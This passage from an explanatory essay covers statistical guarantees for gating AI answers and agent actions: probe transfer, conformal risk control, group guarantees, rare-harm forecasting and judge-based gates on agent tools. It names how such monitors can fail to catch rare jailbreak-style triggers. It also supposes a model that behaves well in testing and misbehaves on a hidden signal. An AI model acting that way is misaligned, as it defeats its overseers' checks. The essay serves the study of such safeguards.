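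Confidence can also transfer between languages. Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, trained a linear probe on a model's answers to French questions and tested it on Spanish, English, Polish, Russian and Japanese without retraining. It often did nearly as well as a probe trained on the target language, although it generally ranked answers less well in languages less similar to French.

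The result for Spanish shows why good ranking isn't enough to justify reusing a threshold. With Qwen3 8B and translated factual questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.82 in both French and Spanish, so it ranked answers equally well. But its calibration error was 0.12 in French and 0.20 in Spanish. Kyriakou and colleagues suggest that calibration suffers when the model's accuracy differs between languages. Accuracy can't explain the Spanish result, because the model answered 18 percent of the questions correctly in both languages.

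In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared 19 kinds of input to a probe on seven datasets. The probes performed worse on new datasets, and worse still when the format also changed, for example from short answers to multiple choice. Raw activations worked best on familiar data, but performance dropped less on new tasks when the probes used summary measures, such as how widely the activations vary. Probes trained on short benchmark questions were still useful for checking individual claims in long texts about people, cities, films and other subjects, although the results varied.

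Srey and colleagues found that linear probes transferred better than more complex ones, whereas Stacey and colleagues found that they could be much less reliable. The difference may come from how the researchers fitted them. The worst linear probes in ProbeDrift had weights calculated directly from a formula. Those trained step by step, as in Srey and colleagues' study, had a ratio of 0.26 on different tasks, about the same as the small neural network's 0.25.

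### What separates the successes from the failures

Confidence scores transfer best when only one aspect of the task changes. The judge probes always compared two responses, the French probe was tested on much the same questions in other languages, and the probes of Azizian and colleagues transferred between sets of general-knowledge questions. Transfer was much worse between general knowledge and mathematics, and between summarising and answering questions. Keeping the same type of task is not enough, since the ProbeDrift probe did no better after training on one other dataset from the same task than after training on a different task.

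Varied training data seems to help when some of it resembles the new task. In ProbeDrift, the best results on unfamiliar short answers came from training on a range of datasets that included the same task. The judge probes were also trained on varied data. But the probes that Azizian and colleagues trained on six datasets show that variety doesn't guarantee success.

The studies also differ in how hard their tests are. Stacey and colleagues reviewed earlier papers on probes and found that 54 percent tested only one type of shift. Claims of good transfer were often based on milder shifts or artificial data. Most of the successes concern ranking or average calibration, while a guarantee depends on the error rate above a particular threshold. A score can rank answers well on a new task and still have an error rate of 25 percent above the old threshold.

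### Reusing a score with a new threshold

A score that ranks answers well is still useful, because the company can keep it and choose a new threshold for the new task. To do that, it needs labels for a random sample of legal answers. With those labels, a poor score again can't void the guarantee.

The company can test a threshold by labelling only a random sample of the answers that score at least that high. Suppose it decides in advance to test a threshold of 0.97 on legal questions. It collects legal answers that score at least 0.97 and labels a random 100 of them. If 3 of the 100 are wrong, the upper bound on the selective risk is 6.6 percent at δ = 0.1, so the system may release legal answers that score at least 0.97. The company can then test the next threshold on its list by labelling a random sample of all the answers that score at least that high.

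If the score ranks legal answers poorly, even the strictest threshold may fail, in which case the system will pass every legal question to a person. The company could then train a new probe on legal answers. On the benchmarks Srey and colleagues used, 128 to 256 labelled examples were enough to train a useful probe, and further examples added little. The company would need a separate set of labelled answers to calibrate the new threshold.

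## Risk that is assumed to fall as the threshold tightens

When the company looks for a new threshold for legal answers, it will probably expect a stricter one to be safer. This is true for the joint error, because a stricter threshold never releases an extra bad answer. But selective risk is a fraction, and raising λ removes answers from both its numerator and its denominator. If the removed answers are wrong less often than the released answers as a whole, selective risk rises.

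Suppose the company sorts its 500 calibration answers by confidence. The 100 most confident answers include 12 errors, perhaps because the model learned an outdated refund policy and repeats it confidently. The next 300 include 12 errors, and the last 100 include 20. The table shows three possible thresholds, from strictest to loosest. The last column gives the binomial upper bound on the selective risk with δ = 0.1, rounded to a whole percentage.

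| Answers released | Errors released | Joint error | Selective risk | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 2.4% | 12% | 17% |
| 400 | 24 | 4.8% | 6% | 8% |
| 500 | 44 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 11% |

As the threshold tightens, the joint error falls steadily. The selective risk falls from 8.8 to 6 percent and then doubles to 12 percent.

### What an early failure costs

With a 10 percent target, the threshold that releases 400 answers would pass if tested alone, because its risk has an upper bound of 8 percent. But fixed-sequence testing usually starts from the strictest threshold, which fails here with a bound of 17 percent. The procedure then stops without certifying any threshold, so the system sends all 500 questions to a person, even though the 400-answer threshold was next in the sequence.

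The guarantee still holds, however, because it depends only on the test of the first bad threshold on the list, whatever the risks of the thresholds after it. Suppose the true selective risks match those in the table, so that only the strictest threshold is bad. With 100 released answers, that threshold passes only if at most five are wrong. At a true error rate of 12 percent, this happens in about 1.5 percent of calibration sets, well below the 10 percent limit set by δ.

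Jung and colleagues, who used this procedure to calibrate their judges, describe the selective risk as "near-monotonic" and say that this allows them to use fixed-sequence testing. The argument for validity doesn't depend on that condition. Near-monotonicity matters because stopping at the first failure then misses few good thresholds.

The company can't skip the failed test and continue down the list, because each extra attempt is another chance to pass a bad threshold by luck. It could decide in advance to divide δ equally among the three thresholds and test each one separately. The bound for the middle threshold then rises from about 8 to about 9 percent, and the threshold still passes. The company could instead put the middle threshold first on the list. Any order is valid as long as the company chooses it without looking at the calibration data.

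### When the guarantee itself fails

Conformal risk control lacks this protection because it deploys the lowest threshold that passes, without checking whether the stricter ones pass too. If the loss can only fall as λ rises, the stricter thresholds pass automatically. Otherwise, the lowest passing threshold may have passed by chance.

In *Conformal Risk Control*, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when this assumption fails, the expected loss can be almost as large as the maximum possible loss. Their example has N thresholds plus a strictest setting at which the loss is always zero. At each of the N thresholds, the loss on each case is drawn independently and is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so every one of these thresholds has a true risk of p.

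Let q be the probability that a particular threshold passes on the calibration data. The algorithm falls back on the safe setting only if all N thresholds fail, which has probability (1 − q)ᴺ. The expected loss on the next case is therefore

E[L(λ̂)] = p · (1 − (1 − q)ᴺ).

However small q is, (1 − q)ᴺ approaches zero as N grows, and the expected loss approaches p. Since p can be arbitrarily close to 1, the expected loss can be too, whatever the target.

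For example, with 10 calibration cases, a 10 percent target and losses decided by fair coin flips, the condition (k + 1)/11 ≤ 0.1 allows no losses. A threshold therefore passes only if all ten flips come up zero, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance. With 10,000 thresholds, about ten will pass by luck, and the chance that none does is less than 1 in 10,000. The algorithm almost always deploys one of these thresholds, so the risk is 50 percent instead of the promised 10 percent. The formula for q in the paper's appendix allows one loss too many when (n + 1)α isn't a whole number, but this doesn't affect the conclusion.

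The failure depends on how many thresholds the algorithm searches relative to the amount of data. With the same 10 cases but only 100 thresholds, the expected loss is 4.7 percent, which is within the target. With 1,000 thresholds, it is 31 percent. With the original 10,000 thresholds and 20 calibration cases instead of 10, it is 9.1 percent.

If an answer scores 0.93, a system with an ordinary confidence threshold releases it at every threshold up to 0.93 and withholds it at every higher one, so the answer's loss changes only once. Unlike independent coin flips, the losses at 0.90 and 0.901 are therefore nearly always the same, and searching both adds little chance of a lucky result. The coin-flip example proves that the theorem needs some condition on the loss, but the danger is much smaller with an ordinary confidence threshold.

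### Losses that rise when the system withholds an answer

A loss is not monotone when withholding an answer can be worse than releasing it. This can easily happen in alignment work, where a company may want to penalise both harmful answers and needless refusals. Suppose the loss is 1 when the system releases an unacceptable answer, 0.2 when it withholds an acceptable one, and 0 otherwise. Raising λ past an unacceptable answer lowers the loss on that answer from 1 to 0, but raising it past an acceptable answer increases the loss from 0 to 0.2.

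In the example above, releasing all 500 answers gives an average loss of 44/500, or 8.8 percent. Releasing 400 gives 24 errors and 80 needless refusals, for an average of 8 percent. Releasing only the top 100 withholds 368 acceptable answers and raises the average loss to 17.1 percent. Withholding everything gives 18.2 percent, so even the strictest setting exceeds a 10 percent target. Conformal risk control also assumes that the loss on every case is within the target at the strictest setting, and this loss violates that assumption too.

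The company might also count mistakes by the people who take over withheld questions. If an employee wrongly answers a question that the system would have answered correctly, tightening the threshold has caused an error.

Selective risk has the same structure once it is written as an expected loss. Angelopoulos does this by assigning a loss of 0 to a right answer that the system releases, 1 to a wrong answer that it releases, and α to any answer it withholds. If the answer rate is r and the selective risk is s, the average loss is

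r·s + (1 − r)·α,

which is at most α exactly when s is at most α (provided the system releases anything). With a 10 percent target, raising λ past a right answer increases its loss from 0 to 0.1.

A company can often avoid the problem by keeping the two kinds of failure separate. It could use conformal risk control to limit harmful releases, which can only fall as λ rises, and report the rate of needless refusals without bounding it. The guarantee on harm would then need no correction, though the company would have no guarantee on refusals.

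### Replacing the loss with its running maximum

If the company does want to control a combined loss, the simplest repair is to make it monotone. Angelopoulos and colleagues replace the loss on each case with the largest loss that the case would have at the current threshold or any stricter one:

L̃ᵢ(λ) = max of Lᵢ(λ′) over all λ′ ≥ λ.

L̃(λ) is the maximum of the original loss over all thresholds at or above λ (strictly, the supremum, since a maximum may not exist on a continuous range). Raising λ leaves fewer thresholds to take the maximum over, so L̃ never increases, and conformal risk control can bound its average at α. Since L̃ is never smaller than the original loss, the average of the original loss is then at most α too. This guarantee is as strong as the usual one and holds for any sample size.

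The further the loss is from monotone, the more the running maximum raises it. If the loss rises only occasionally and by small amounts, the running maximum hardly changes it. For the combined loss above, the running maximum gives every acceptable answer a loss of 0.2 at every threshold, because some stricter threshold would withhold that answer. The average can't fall below 18.2 percent, so no threshold meets the target.

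The same thing happens with selective risk. At a strict enough threshold, the system withholds any given answer, so the running maximum is at least α for every case. It is 1 for wrong answers that the system releases and α for everything else, which gives an average of

α + (1 − α) × joint error.

This is never below α, and conformal risk control adds about 1/(n + 1) for the unseen case, so the condition always fails and the system releases nothing.

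### Taking the running maximum of the average

Angelopoulos and colleagues also propose a milder version, which averages the losses first and then takes the running maximum:

R̂↑(λ) = max of R̂(λ′) over all λ′ ≥ λ.

The average loss at a single threshold mixes losses that have risen with losses that have fallen, so the running maximum of the average is usually much lower than the average of the individual maxima. But the proof covers only the limit as the calibration set grows. Angelopoulos and colleagues say it is unknown whether the method controls risk for a finite sample.

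This version shares a weakness with fixed-sequence testing, which is that one bad threshold near the strict end rules out every looser one. In the table, the strictest threshold has a selective risk of 12 percent and an average selective loss of 10.4 percent. The running maximum is therefore at least 10.4 percent at every looser threshold, so none can pass.

Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, tested the method on two open language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They used CoQA, which has conversational questions about a passage, and MedMCQA, which has multiple-choice medical questions. With a 15 percent target, they report an average selective risk of 14.3 percent on CoQA and 13.8 percent on MedMCQA. The system answered 46.2 percent of questions on CoQA and 58.7 percent on MedMCQA, about seven percentage points more on each than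 with the binomial bound. But its selective risk exceeded the target in 13 percent of random splits on CoQA and 8 percent on MedMCQA, compared with no more than 3 percent for the binomial bound.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the published method. Lin and Dong's rule totals the released errors, subtracts 0.15 for every released answer, and adds a safety margin of about 0.85. The result must be at most zero at the current threshold and every stricter one. At the strictest threshold the system releases one answer, so even if that answer is right, the result is −0.15 + 0.85 = 0.7, which is above zero. The rule can therefore release answers only if at least six tie for the highest score. Lin and Dong also report that using the running maximum of each individual loss released 12.8 and 18.9 percent of answers, although by the same argument it should release none. The experiments may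 have involved ties or a slightly different rule, so they are weak evidence for the published rule.

In practice, the company could exclude thresholds that release very few answers. It would have to choose the minimum number of answers without looking at the calibration data, and the guarantee would still be only asymptotic.

### Choosing a threshold that one case can't move far

Another approach, used by Angelopoulos, keeps the original loss and relies on stability instead of monotonicity. For a rule with stability β, the bound on the risk rises from α to α + β. The user can restore the bound to α by aiming for α − β, if the rule can meet this stricter target.

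For selective risk, Angelopoulos studies the rule that picks the lowest threshold at which the average selective loss on the calibration data is at most α. He proves that

β = 2 · max(α, 1 − α) · E[K] / (n + 1)

is large enough, where K measures how far the threshold can move. To find K, rank all n + 1 cases by confidence, remove each case in turn, and record the largest number of places that the threshold shifts. With 500 calibration cases and a 10 percent target, an expected shift of three places gives β = 1.8 × 3/501, or 1.1 percentage points.

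This bounds the average selective loss, not the selective risk. Even when the average loss is at most α + β, the selective risk can be as high as α + β/r, where r is the answer rate. If the system answers 40 percent of questions, an excess of 1.1 points in the loss allows an excess of 2.7 points in the risk. The paper's corollary on selective accuracy omits the division by r, which appears to be a mistake.

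The division matters most when the system answers few questions. Suppose the confidence score is useless and every answer has a 15 percent chance of being wrong. Even with the usual correction for the unseen case, conformal risk control would find a passing threshold in about 40 percent of calibration sets, typically because the most confident answers happened to be right. The answers the system then released would still be wrong 15 percent of the time, so the selective risk would be five points above the 10 percent target. The average selective loss would exceed that target by well under one point, because the system would release few answers.

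K can be very large if two distant thresholds both have error rates close to the target. Suppose the system can release 450 answers with exactly 45 errors, which just meets a 10 percent target, but the error rate is above 10 percent at every threshold that releases between 151 and 449 answers. Removing one correct answer leaves 45 errors among 449, just over 10 percent, so the threshold jumps to the one that releases 150 answers. K is then about 300. Angelopoulos also gives a simpler bound on K, based on how often the running error rate falls within a narrow band just above the target. That bound doesn't seem to allow for such jumps, because the error rate can be well above the band at most of the thresholds skipped.

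The loss of stability was small in the experiments. For image classification on ImageNet, with 1,000 calibration images and a target accuracy of 90 percent, the estimate of β was 0.006. Accuracy on the released predictions was just below 90 percent without the correction and slightly above it with the correction. *Learn then Test* released fewer predictions, as expected from its stronger guarantee.

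The correction was even smaller for outlining polyps in medical images. The loss was the share of highlighted pixels that didn't belong to a polyp, which can rise or fall as the threshold changes. With 500 calibration images, the estimate of β was about 0.00007, and the results with and without the correction were almost identical. Each image contains many pixels, so its loss tends to change gradually rather than jumping between 0 and 1. Gradual changes also give a smaller theoretical bound on the excess risk. If the loss on a case changes by at most L per unit of threshold, and the average loss crosses the target with a slope of at least s, the excess risk is at most L/(s(n + 1)). This bound also requires the average loss to stay clear of the target at looser thresholds, so that removing one case can't cause a jump to a distant crossing.

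### Paying for the number of thresholds

The company can also accept that searching many thresholds creates opportunities for luck, and subtract the cost from its target. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, calculate this cost for a finite list of m thresholds and any loss between 0 and 1. They prove that ordinary conformal risk control has an expected risk of at most α + D, where

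D = √(ln(2m) / 2n) + 1 / (2√(2n · ln(2m))).

The proof bounds the largest gap between observed and true risk across the m thresholds on the list. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that an average is far from its expected value, and the proof applies it to each threshold separately. Adding up these m probabilities limits the chance of a large gap at any threshold. If there is no large gap, a threshold with acceptable observed risk can't have a much higher true risk. The argument requires the cases to be independent, not just exchangeable.

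The amount D that must be subtracted from the target grows roughly as √(log m / n), where m is the number of thresholds and n is the number of calibration cases. For 1,000 thresholds and 500 cases, this expression is about 0.12, and the full formula gives D = 0.093. A company with a 10 percent target would have to aim for 0.7 percent, which allows only two full losses among the 500 cases. Angelopoulos proves a similar bound for a list of thresholds, which is about 0.115 for the same m and n.

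Shortening the list of thresholds helps only modestly, because D depends on the logarithm of m. With three thresholds and 500 cases, D is 0.054. Adding data is more effective, although reducing D to one percentage point with 1,000 thresholds would take about 43,000 labelled cases. Releasing 400 answers gave an average combined loss on harm and refusal of 8 percent, far above the adjusted target of 4.6 percent for three thresholds and 500 cases. With 5,000 cases and the same average losses, the adjusted target would be 8.3 percent and the threshold would pass.

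Aldirawi and colleagues prove that the worst-case excess risk for conformal risk control does grow at the rate √(log m / n). Their example, like the coin flips, has many thresholds with risk slightly above the target and one exactly on it. Suppose the target is 10 percent and there are 500 calibration cases, 999 thresholds with a true risk of 14 percent and one fallback with a true risk of 10 percent. Each bad threshold has about a 0.3 percent chance of passing, so at least one passes in about 95 percent of calibration sets. The expected risk is then about 13.8 percent. The result applies only to this selection rule, so a different rule might do better.

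The adjusted method also needs a fallback for when no threshold passes, and the true risk of that fallback must be within the adjusted target. Withholding everything gives a risk of zero for the joint error. For the selective loss, it gives exactly α, which is above the adjusted target of α − D, and for the combined loss it gives 18.2 percent. The company would need evidence that some other setting is safe for the selective and combined losses.

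This condition probably failed in one of the paper's experiments. The experiment used a model that detects objects in photographs, with a loss that combined missed objects and a penalty for reporting too many. With 2,500 calibration images, 200 thresholds and a target of 33 percent, the adjusted target was about 29 percent. The fallback's observed risk was about 32 percent, which is above the adjusted target, so the theorem doesn't appear to cover the result.

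| Method | Random splits above the 33% target | Average number of objects reported |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal risk control | 48% | 5.1 |
| Running maximum of each loss | 2% | 12.6 |
| Target lowered by D | 1% | 8.7 |

Ordinary conformal risk control bounds only the average risk, which was close to 33 percent here, so the 48 percent of splits that exceeded the target do not mean that it failed. The other methods exceeded the target less often largely because they were set to a lower risk level. The correction based on stability was small, and with it 45 percent of splits still exceeded the target.

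If the loss changes gradually with the threshold, nearby thresholds have nearly equal risks, so a much finer list of thresholds adds few chances for a lucky result. Aldirawi and colleagues can then replace D with a bound that doesn't depend on the number of thresholds. This refinement doesn't apply directly to a system that either releases or withholds each answer, because the loss on an answer jumps when the threshold passes that answer's score.

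### What calibration data can check

The company can tell from a loss's definition whether it is monotone, before collecting any data. It also knows the number of thresholds, the number of cases and the largest possible loss, which are all it needs to calculate D. But it can't confirm from the data that its cases are independent.

The company can use labelled data to test whether the fallback is safe. If the loss is yes-or-no, it can calculate a binomial upper bound on the fallback's true risk from a separate random sample. A bound below the adjusted target is good evidence that the condition holds, although the test has some chance of being wrong.

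Stability is harder to check. Angelopoulos estimates β with the bootstrap, which treats the calibration set as the whole population. In the running example, the company would draw 501 cases from its 500 with replacement and choose a threshold using all of them. It would then leave out each case in turn, choose the threshold again, and measure the average increase in loss on the omitted cases. Repeating this for many draws gives an estimate of β. The estimates worked well in the experiments, but nobody has proved that they are reliable, and Angelopoulos leaves that proof to future work. A guarantee that relies on an estimated β is therefore approximate, even though the theorem is exact when β is known.

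For methods with only an asymptotic guarantee, the data can't show that 500 cases are enough. Repeated random splits may reveal a large excess, but a good average over splits of one dataset doesn't establish a bound for other datasets of the same size.

The company can also use data to decide where fixed-sequence testing should begin, as long as it doesn't use the same cases for the tests. Suppose it sets aside 200 of its 500 labelled answers and finds five errors among the 40 most confident. This suggests that very strict thresholds may fail, so the company first tests the threshold that releases about 80 percent of answers. If that threshold releases 240 of the other 300 answers and 14 of those 240 are wrong, the upper bound on the selective risk is about 8 percent, and the company can deploy the threshold.

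## Averages applied to groups, rare harms and long tasks

Even if every assumption so far holds, the guarantee limits only an average over cases, which statisticians call a marginal guarantee. It is easily mistaken for a guarantee about one person, one topic, a catastrophe or a whole task.

Suppose the company in the running example sets a 5 percent target for the joint error. For 95 percent of its users, 2 percent of prompts end in a released error. For the other 5 percent, perhaps those who write in a less common language, 40 percent of prompts do. If everyone sends the same number of prompts, the joint error is 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 40 = 3.9 percent. This meets the target, although the small group gets more than half of all the errors. If a group sends a share s of the prompts, a marginal guarantee with target α allows an error rate of up to α/s in that group. The system could therefore release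 an error on every prompt from the small group and still meet the 5 percent target, as long as it released no errors elsewhere.

A 5 percent error rate could also mean 10 percent for men and zero for women, an example from Vovk's *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012). The 5 percent figure is then wrong for both groups. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) describe a doctor whose predictions are right for 95 percent of patients overall but might never be right for patients under 25.

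### Why no method can promise the same rate for every prompt

A conditional guarantee would fix this by holding the error rate to the target for each individual input, but Vovk proved that no useful method can provide one without further assumptions about the data. His proof builds on a lemma from Lei and Wasserman's *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (2012), and his theorem concerns inputs that have zero probability of recurring exactly. If a method returns sets of answers and meets the guarantee for each such input, every possible answer, right or wrong, must be in the set with probability at least 1 − α. With four possible answers and α at 10 percent, the average set would contain at least 3.6 of them.

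A similar argument applies to an assistant that either releases or withholds its answer. Suppose a prompt about an obscure visa rule makes up one in a million of all prompts. The 500 calibration cases almost certainly don't include it, so they look the same whether the system's answer is right or wrong, and the system releases the answer equally often either way. If the answer is wrong, every release is an error, so a 10 percent error limit for this prompt lets the system release the answer only about 10 percent of the time. The same limit therefore applies if the answer is right. If all prompts are this rare, the system has to withhold about 90 percent of its answers, however good they are.

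Stronger assumptions can avoid this result. For example, if similar prompts have similar error rates, the company can learn about one prompt from others like it. But the guarantee then depends on that assumption, and a single unusual prompt can violate it without leaving any sign in the data.

Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee is possible, one that covers every group above a certain size. A simple way to keep the error rate at or below 10 percent in every group that makes up at least a tenth of prompts is to hold the overall error rate to 1 percent. Even a group that contained all the errors would then have a rate of at most 10 percent. But this target is very strict, because with 500 calibration cases, conformal risk control would allow only four released errors, instead of the 49 allowed under a 10 percent overall target.

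Their main theorem, which concerns prediction intervals, shows that no method can do much better than this. The difficulty is that a guarantee for every group must also cover groups nobody would think to define, such as an arbitrary collection of the prompts on which the system fails. Better guarantees are possible when the company restricts the groups in advance, for example to patients who resemble each other.

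### Guarantees for chosen groups

If each prompt belongs to exactly one known group, the company can calibrate a separate threshold for each group. This is harder for small groups, which supply few calibration cases. With a 5 percent target, conformal risk control needs at least 19 cases from a group before it can release anything that might be wrong. A group that accounts for 5 percent of prompts would contribute about 25 of the 500 calibration cases, so its threshold would have to block every error among those 25.

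Groups can also overlap. A legal question in French belongs to both the legal group and the French group, and splitting the data by every combination would leave too few cases in each. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) presents a method for overlapping groups, and *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) adapts it to language models.

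Their system splits a model's answer into separate claims and removes those whose confidence scores are too low. The answer counts as a success if no false claim remains. For each calibration answer, the researchers find the lowest threshold that would remove all its false claims. They then fit a threshold that depends on the prompt's groups, for example

threshold = a + b·(1 if legal) + c·(1 if French).

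The fit uses quantile regression, which minimizes a total penalty. With α at 10 percent, each calibration answer that needs a higher threshold than the fitted one adds 0.9 to the penalty per unit of distance, and each that needs a lower one adds 0.1. A small increase in b therefore lowers the penalty at a rate of 0.9 for each legal answer that needs a higher threshold and raises it at a rate of 0.1 for each that needs a lower one. These effects balance when one legal answer in ten needs a higher threshold, so about 10 percent of legal answers fail. The same reasoning applies to c and the French answers.

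The fit must also include the new answer, so that exchangeability applies to it. Its required threshold is unknown, so the method tries the possible values in turn. With a small random adjustment, the failure rate is exactly α in each listed group, on average over calibration sets. The guarantee doesn't cover French legal questions as a combination unless the company lists them as a group too.

Cherian and colleagues tested the method on biographies that GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote of people with Wikipedia pages. They counted a biography as a success if at most three false claims remained. With one threshold for everyone, the failure rate varied with how often people viewed the subject's page, but the group method brought it close to the target at every level of popularity. It did this by keeping more claims about popular subjects and fewer about obscure ones.

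In their other experiment, on medical questions, the target was a 90 percent chance of no false claims. To meet this target using a standard confidence score, the system kept only 24 percent of claims on average. Training a weighted combination of four scores to keep as many claims as possible raised this to 39 percent.

The researchers then let the promised probability vary between prompts, so that the system could keep at least 70 percent of the claims in most answers. For a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90 percent guarantee removed almost the entire answer, while a 63 percent guarantee kept nearly all of it. Across the medical questions, the promised probabilities ranged from 50 to 85 percent and closely matched the actual success rates. A patient who reads "63 percent" at least knows that the chance of a false claim is more than one in three, but this does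 not settle whether a medical service should give such an answer at all.

The method still depends on representative data and informative scores, and both experiments used proxy labels from language models. The company must also decide which groups matter before calibrating. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) criticises this requirement because users may not know in advance what differences to expect.

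For a single calibration set, the error rate in a small group can be far from the target. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives a high-probability bound on this gap that divides by the group's share of the data and grows with the number of groups. For a group with 5 percent of 500 cases, one term of the bound is above 200 percentage points at δ = 0.1, so the bound is useless at this size. The gap is usually much smaller in practice. With a threshold chosen separately from the group's 25 cases and a 5 percent target, the group's true error rate would typically vary by about 4 percentage points between calibration sets.

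### Harms too rare to appear in the sample

An average can also hide differences in severity. With a loss of 0 or 1, a wrong opening time counts the same as instructions that get someone killed. The company could give an ordinary error a loss of 1 and a catastrophic one a loss of 1,000. But conformal risk control assigns the unseen case the largest possible loss. Even with no errors in the calibration set, a 10 percent target would then require 1,000/(n + 1) ≤ 0.1, so the company would need at least 9,999 labelled cases before the system could release anything.

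It could instead set a separate, much lower target for catastrophic answers. Suppose it tests 500 random prompts and finds no such answer. With no errors, the binomial upper bound on the true rate simplifies to

1 − δ^(1/n),

which is 0.6 percent for n = 500 and δ = 0.05. At a million prompts a day, a rate of 0.6 percent would mean 6,000 catastrophic answers a day, and the 500 clean tests can't rule that out.

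For small rates, the 95 percent bound is close to 3/n, so showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million tests with no failures. At one minute per label, that is 50,000 hours, or about 25 years for one person working full time. If the company's plan allowed for one failure, it would need about 4.7 million tests. A judge model could label faster, but if it missed half of all catastrophic answers, the company would need about six million tests with no rejections to establish the same bound.

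Conformal methods have a similar minimum sample size. With n cases and a target of α, conformal risk control can accept a threshold that might release an error only if 1/(n + 1) is at most α. A target of 0.001 therefore requires at least 999 cases, and a target of one in a million requires at least 999,999. With fewer cases, the guarantee still holds, but only because the system releases nothing.

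### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Researchers can learn about rare failures from a smaller sample by measuring how likely each prompt is to cause one. A model may refuse a dangerous request 9,999 times and comply once, so a single test would probably record only a refusal. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability that a prompt produces the harmful behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. They then use the highest probabilities in a test sample to forecast the highest among many more prompts.

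The forecast assumes a particular shape for the tail of the distribution. For a prompt with elicitation probability p, the researchers calculate a score

ψ = −log(−log p),

and assume that, among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ falls along a straight line. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it. Extreme value theory, which studies the largest values in large samples, gives some support for this shape. It also allows two other families of tails, so the straight line is still an assumption.

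For example, suppose that one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability p of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000. The values of −log p are 13.8 and 9.2, so a tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p by two-thirds. Two more tenfold increases would reduce it to 4.1, which gives a forecast of 1.7 percent for the riskiest of 100,000 prompts. If the second measurement had been one in 100,000, the forecast would have been 0.03 percent, about 50 times lower. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

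Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, with prompts designed to obtain dangerous chemical or biological information. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. It was too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

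The forecasts were off by about 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 50. If 72 percent of them were within one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by more than three on average. Most of these errors concerned tiny probabilities, so the average difference between forecast and true probability was below 0.02. But the difference between one in a million and one in a billion matters a great deal when a system answers billions of prompts.

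These forecasts help find risks before launch, but they aren't guarantees. They have no failure probability δ, and Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty estimates to future work. If the tail assumption is wrong, the forecast can be wrong by any amount. The company can check the assumption only up to the largest number of prompts it tests, and the experiments covered at most three orders of magnitude.

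A separate cause of failure could also be too rare to appear in the sample. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 contains a phrase that always makes the model comply. A sample of 1,000 prompts has only a 1 percent chance of including such a prompt. If it doesn't include one, the ten highest scores contain no information about the phrase, and they could still fall almost perfectly on a straight line. The experiments also assumed that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as test prompts, which is unlikely if attackers adapt to the model.

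### Errors over a long task

A low error rate per step can become a high error rate for a whole task. Suppose an agent takes 50 actions to complete a task, and each has a 1 percent chance of being a harmful error. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39.5 percent. If they aren't, it can be anywhere from 1 to 50 percent. It is 1 percent if every task has errors at all 50 steps or at none, and 50 percent if no task has more than one error. The upper limit, known as the union bound, is the sum of the error rates for each step.

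*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies this to gates that check an agent's actions before they take effect. A judge model gives each proposed action a risk score, and the gate blocks actions that score at or above a threshold. The theorem limits how often the gate allows an action that violates the company's policy. To keep the chance of allowing any violation in an H-step task below a target, Ray divides the target by H and calibrates the gate to miss at most that share of violations. By the union bound, this works however errors at different steps depend on each other.

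For a 50-step task and a 5 percent target, the gate may miss only 0.1 percent of violations, so the company needs at least 999 examples of violations to calibrate it. Assuming independent errors would reduce that number only to 975. The requirement is strict partly because it allows for a violation at every step. If the company knew that the agent would attempt a violation in at most one step in ten, the gate could miss 1 percent of them, and 99 examples would be enough.

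With too few examples, the only threshold that meets the target is one that blocks every action. Ray tested 23 judges on 97 legitimate tasks and 35 policy violations from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. A 5 percent target requires at least 19 violations for calibration, even for a single action, but each split had only about half of the 35. The gate therefore blocked everything with all 23 judges, regardless of how good they were.

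With 17 or 18 violations in the calibration set, the threshold had to catch every one to meet a 10 percent target. With Gemma-2-9B as the judge, the gate missed about 1 percent of violations in the test data but blocked 78 percent of legitimate requests. A larger calibration set would allow the threshold to miss a few violations that look harmless, which could greatly reduce false alarms.

Ray also shows how to avoid dividing the target by H. The company records whole tasks and assigns a loss of 1 to any task in which the gate allows at least one violation. Conformal risk control then treats each task as one case, so a 5 percent target requires only 19 tasks, however long they are. The calibration data already reflect any tendency of errors to occur together. But the guarantee requires that whole tasks be exchangeable and that blocking one action not change what the agent does next.

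The result is again an average, this time over tasks. Suppose half of the tasks have 10 steps and half have 90, with an independent 1 percent chance of error at each step. About 10 percent of the short tasks and 60 percent of the long ones will contain an error, for an average of about 35 percent. That average understates the risk for a user who mostly runs long tasks.

### Average-case and worst-case guarantees

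All of these bounds are average-case guarantees, which limit how often a system fails over some distribution of cases. A worst-case guarantee would rule out failure on every input. The difference matters most if a model might behave well during testing but badly when it encounters a rare signal, such as the solution to an unsolved mathematical problem. No test set would contain that signal, so the model would pass.

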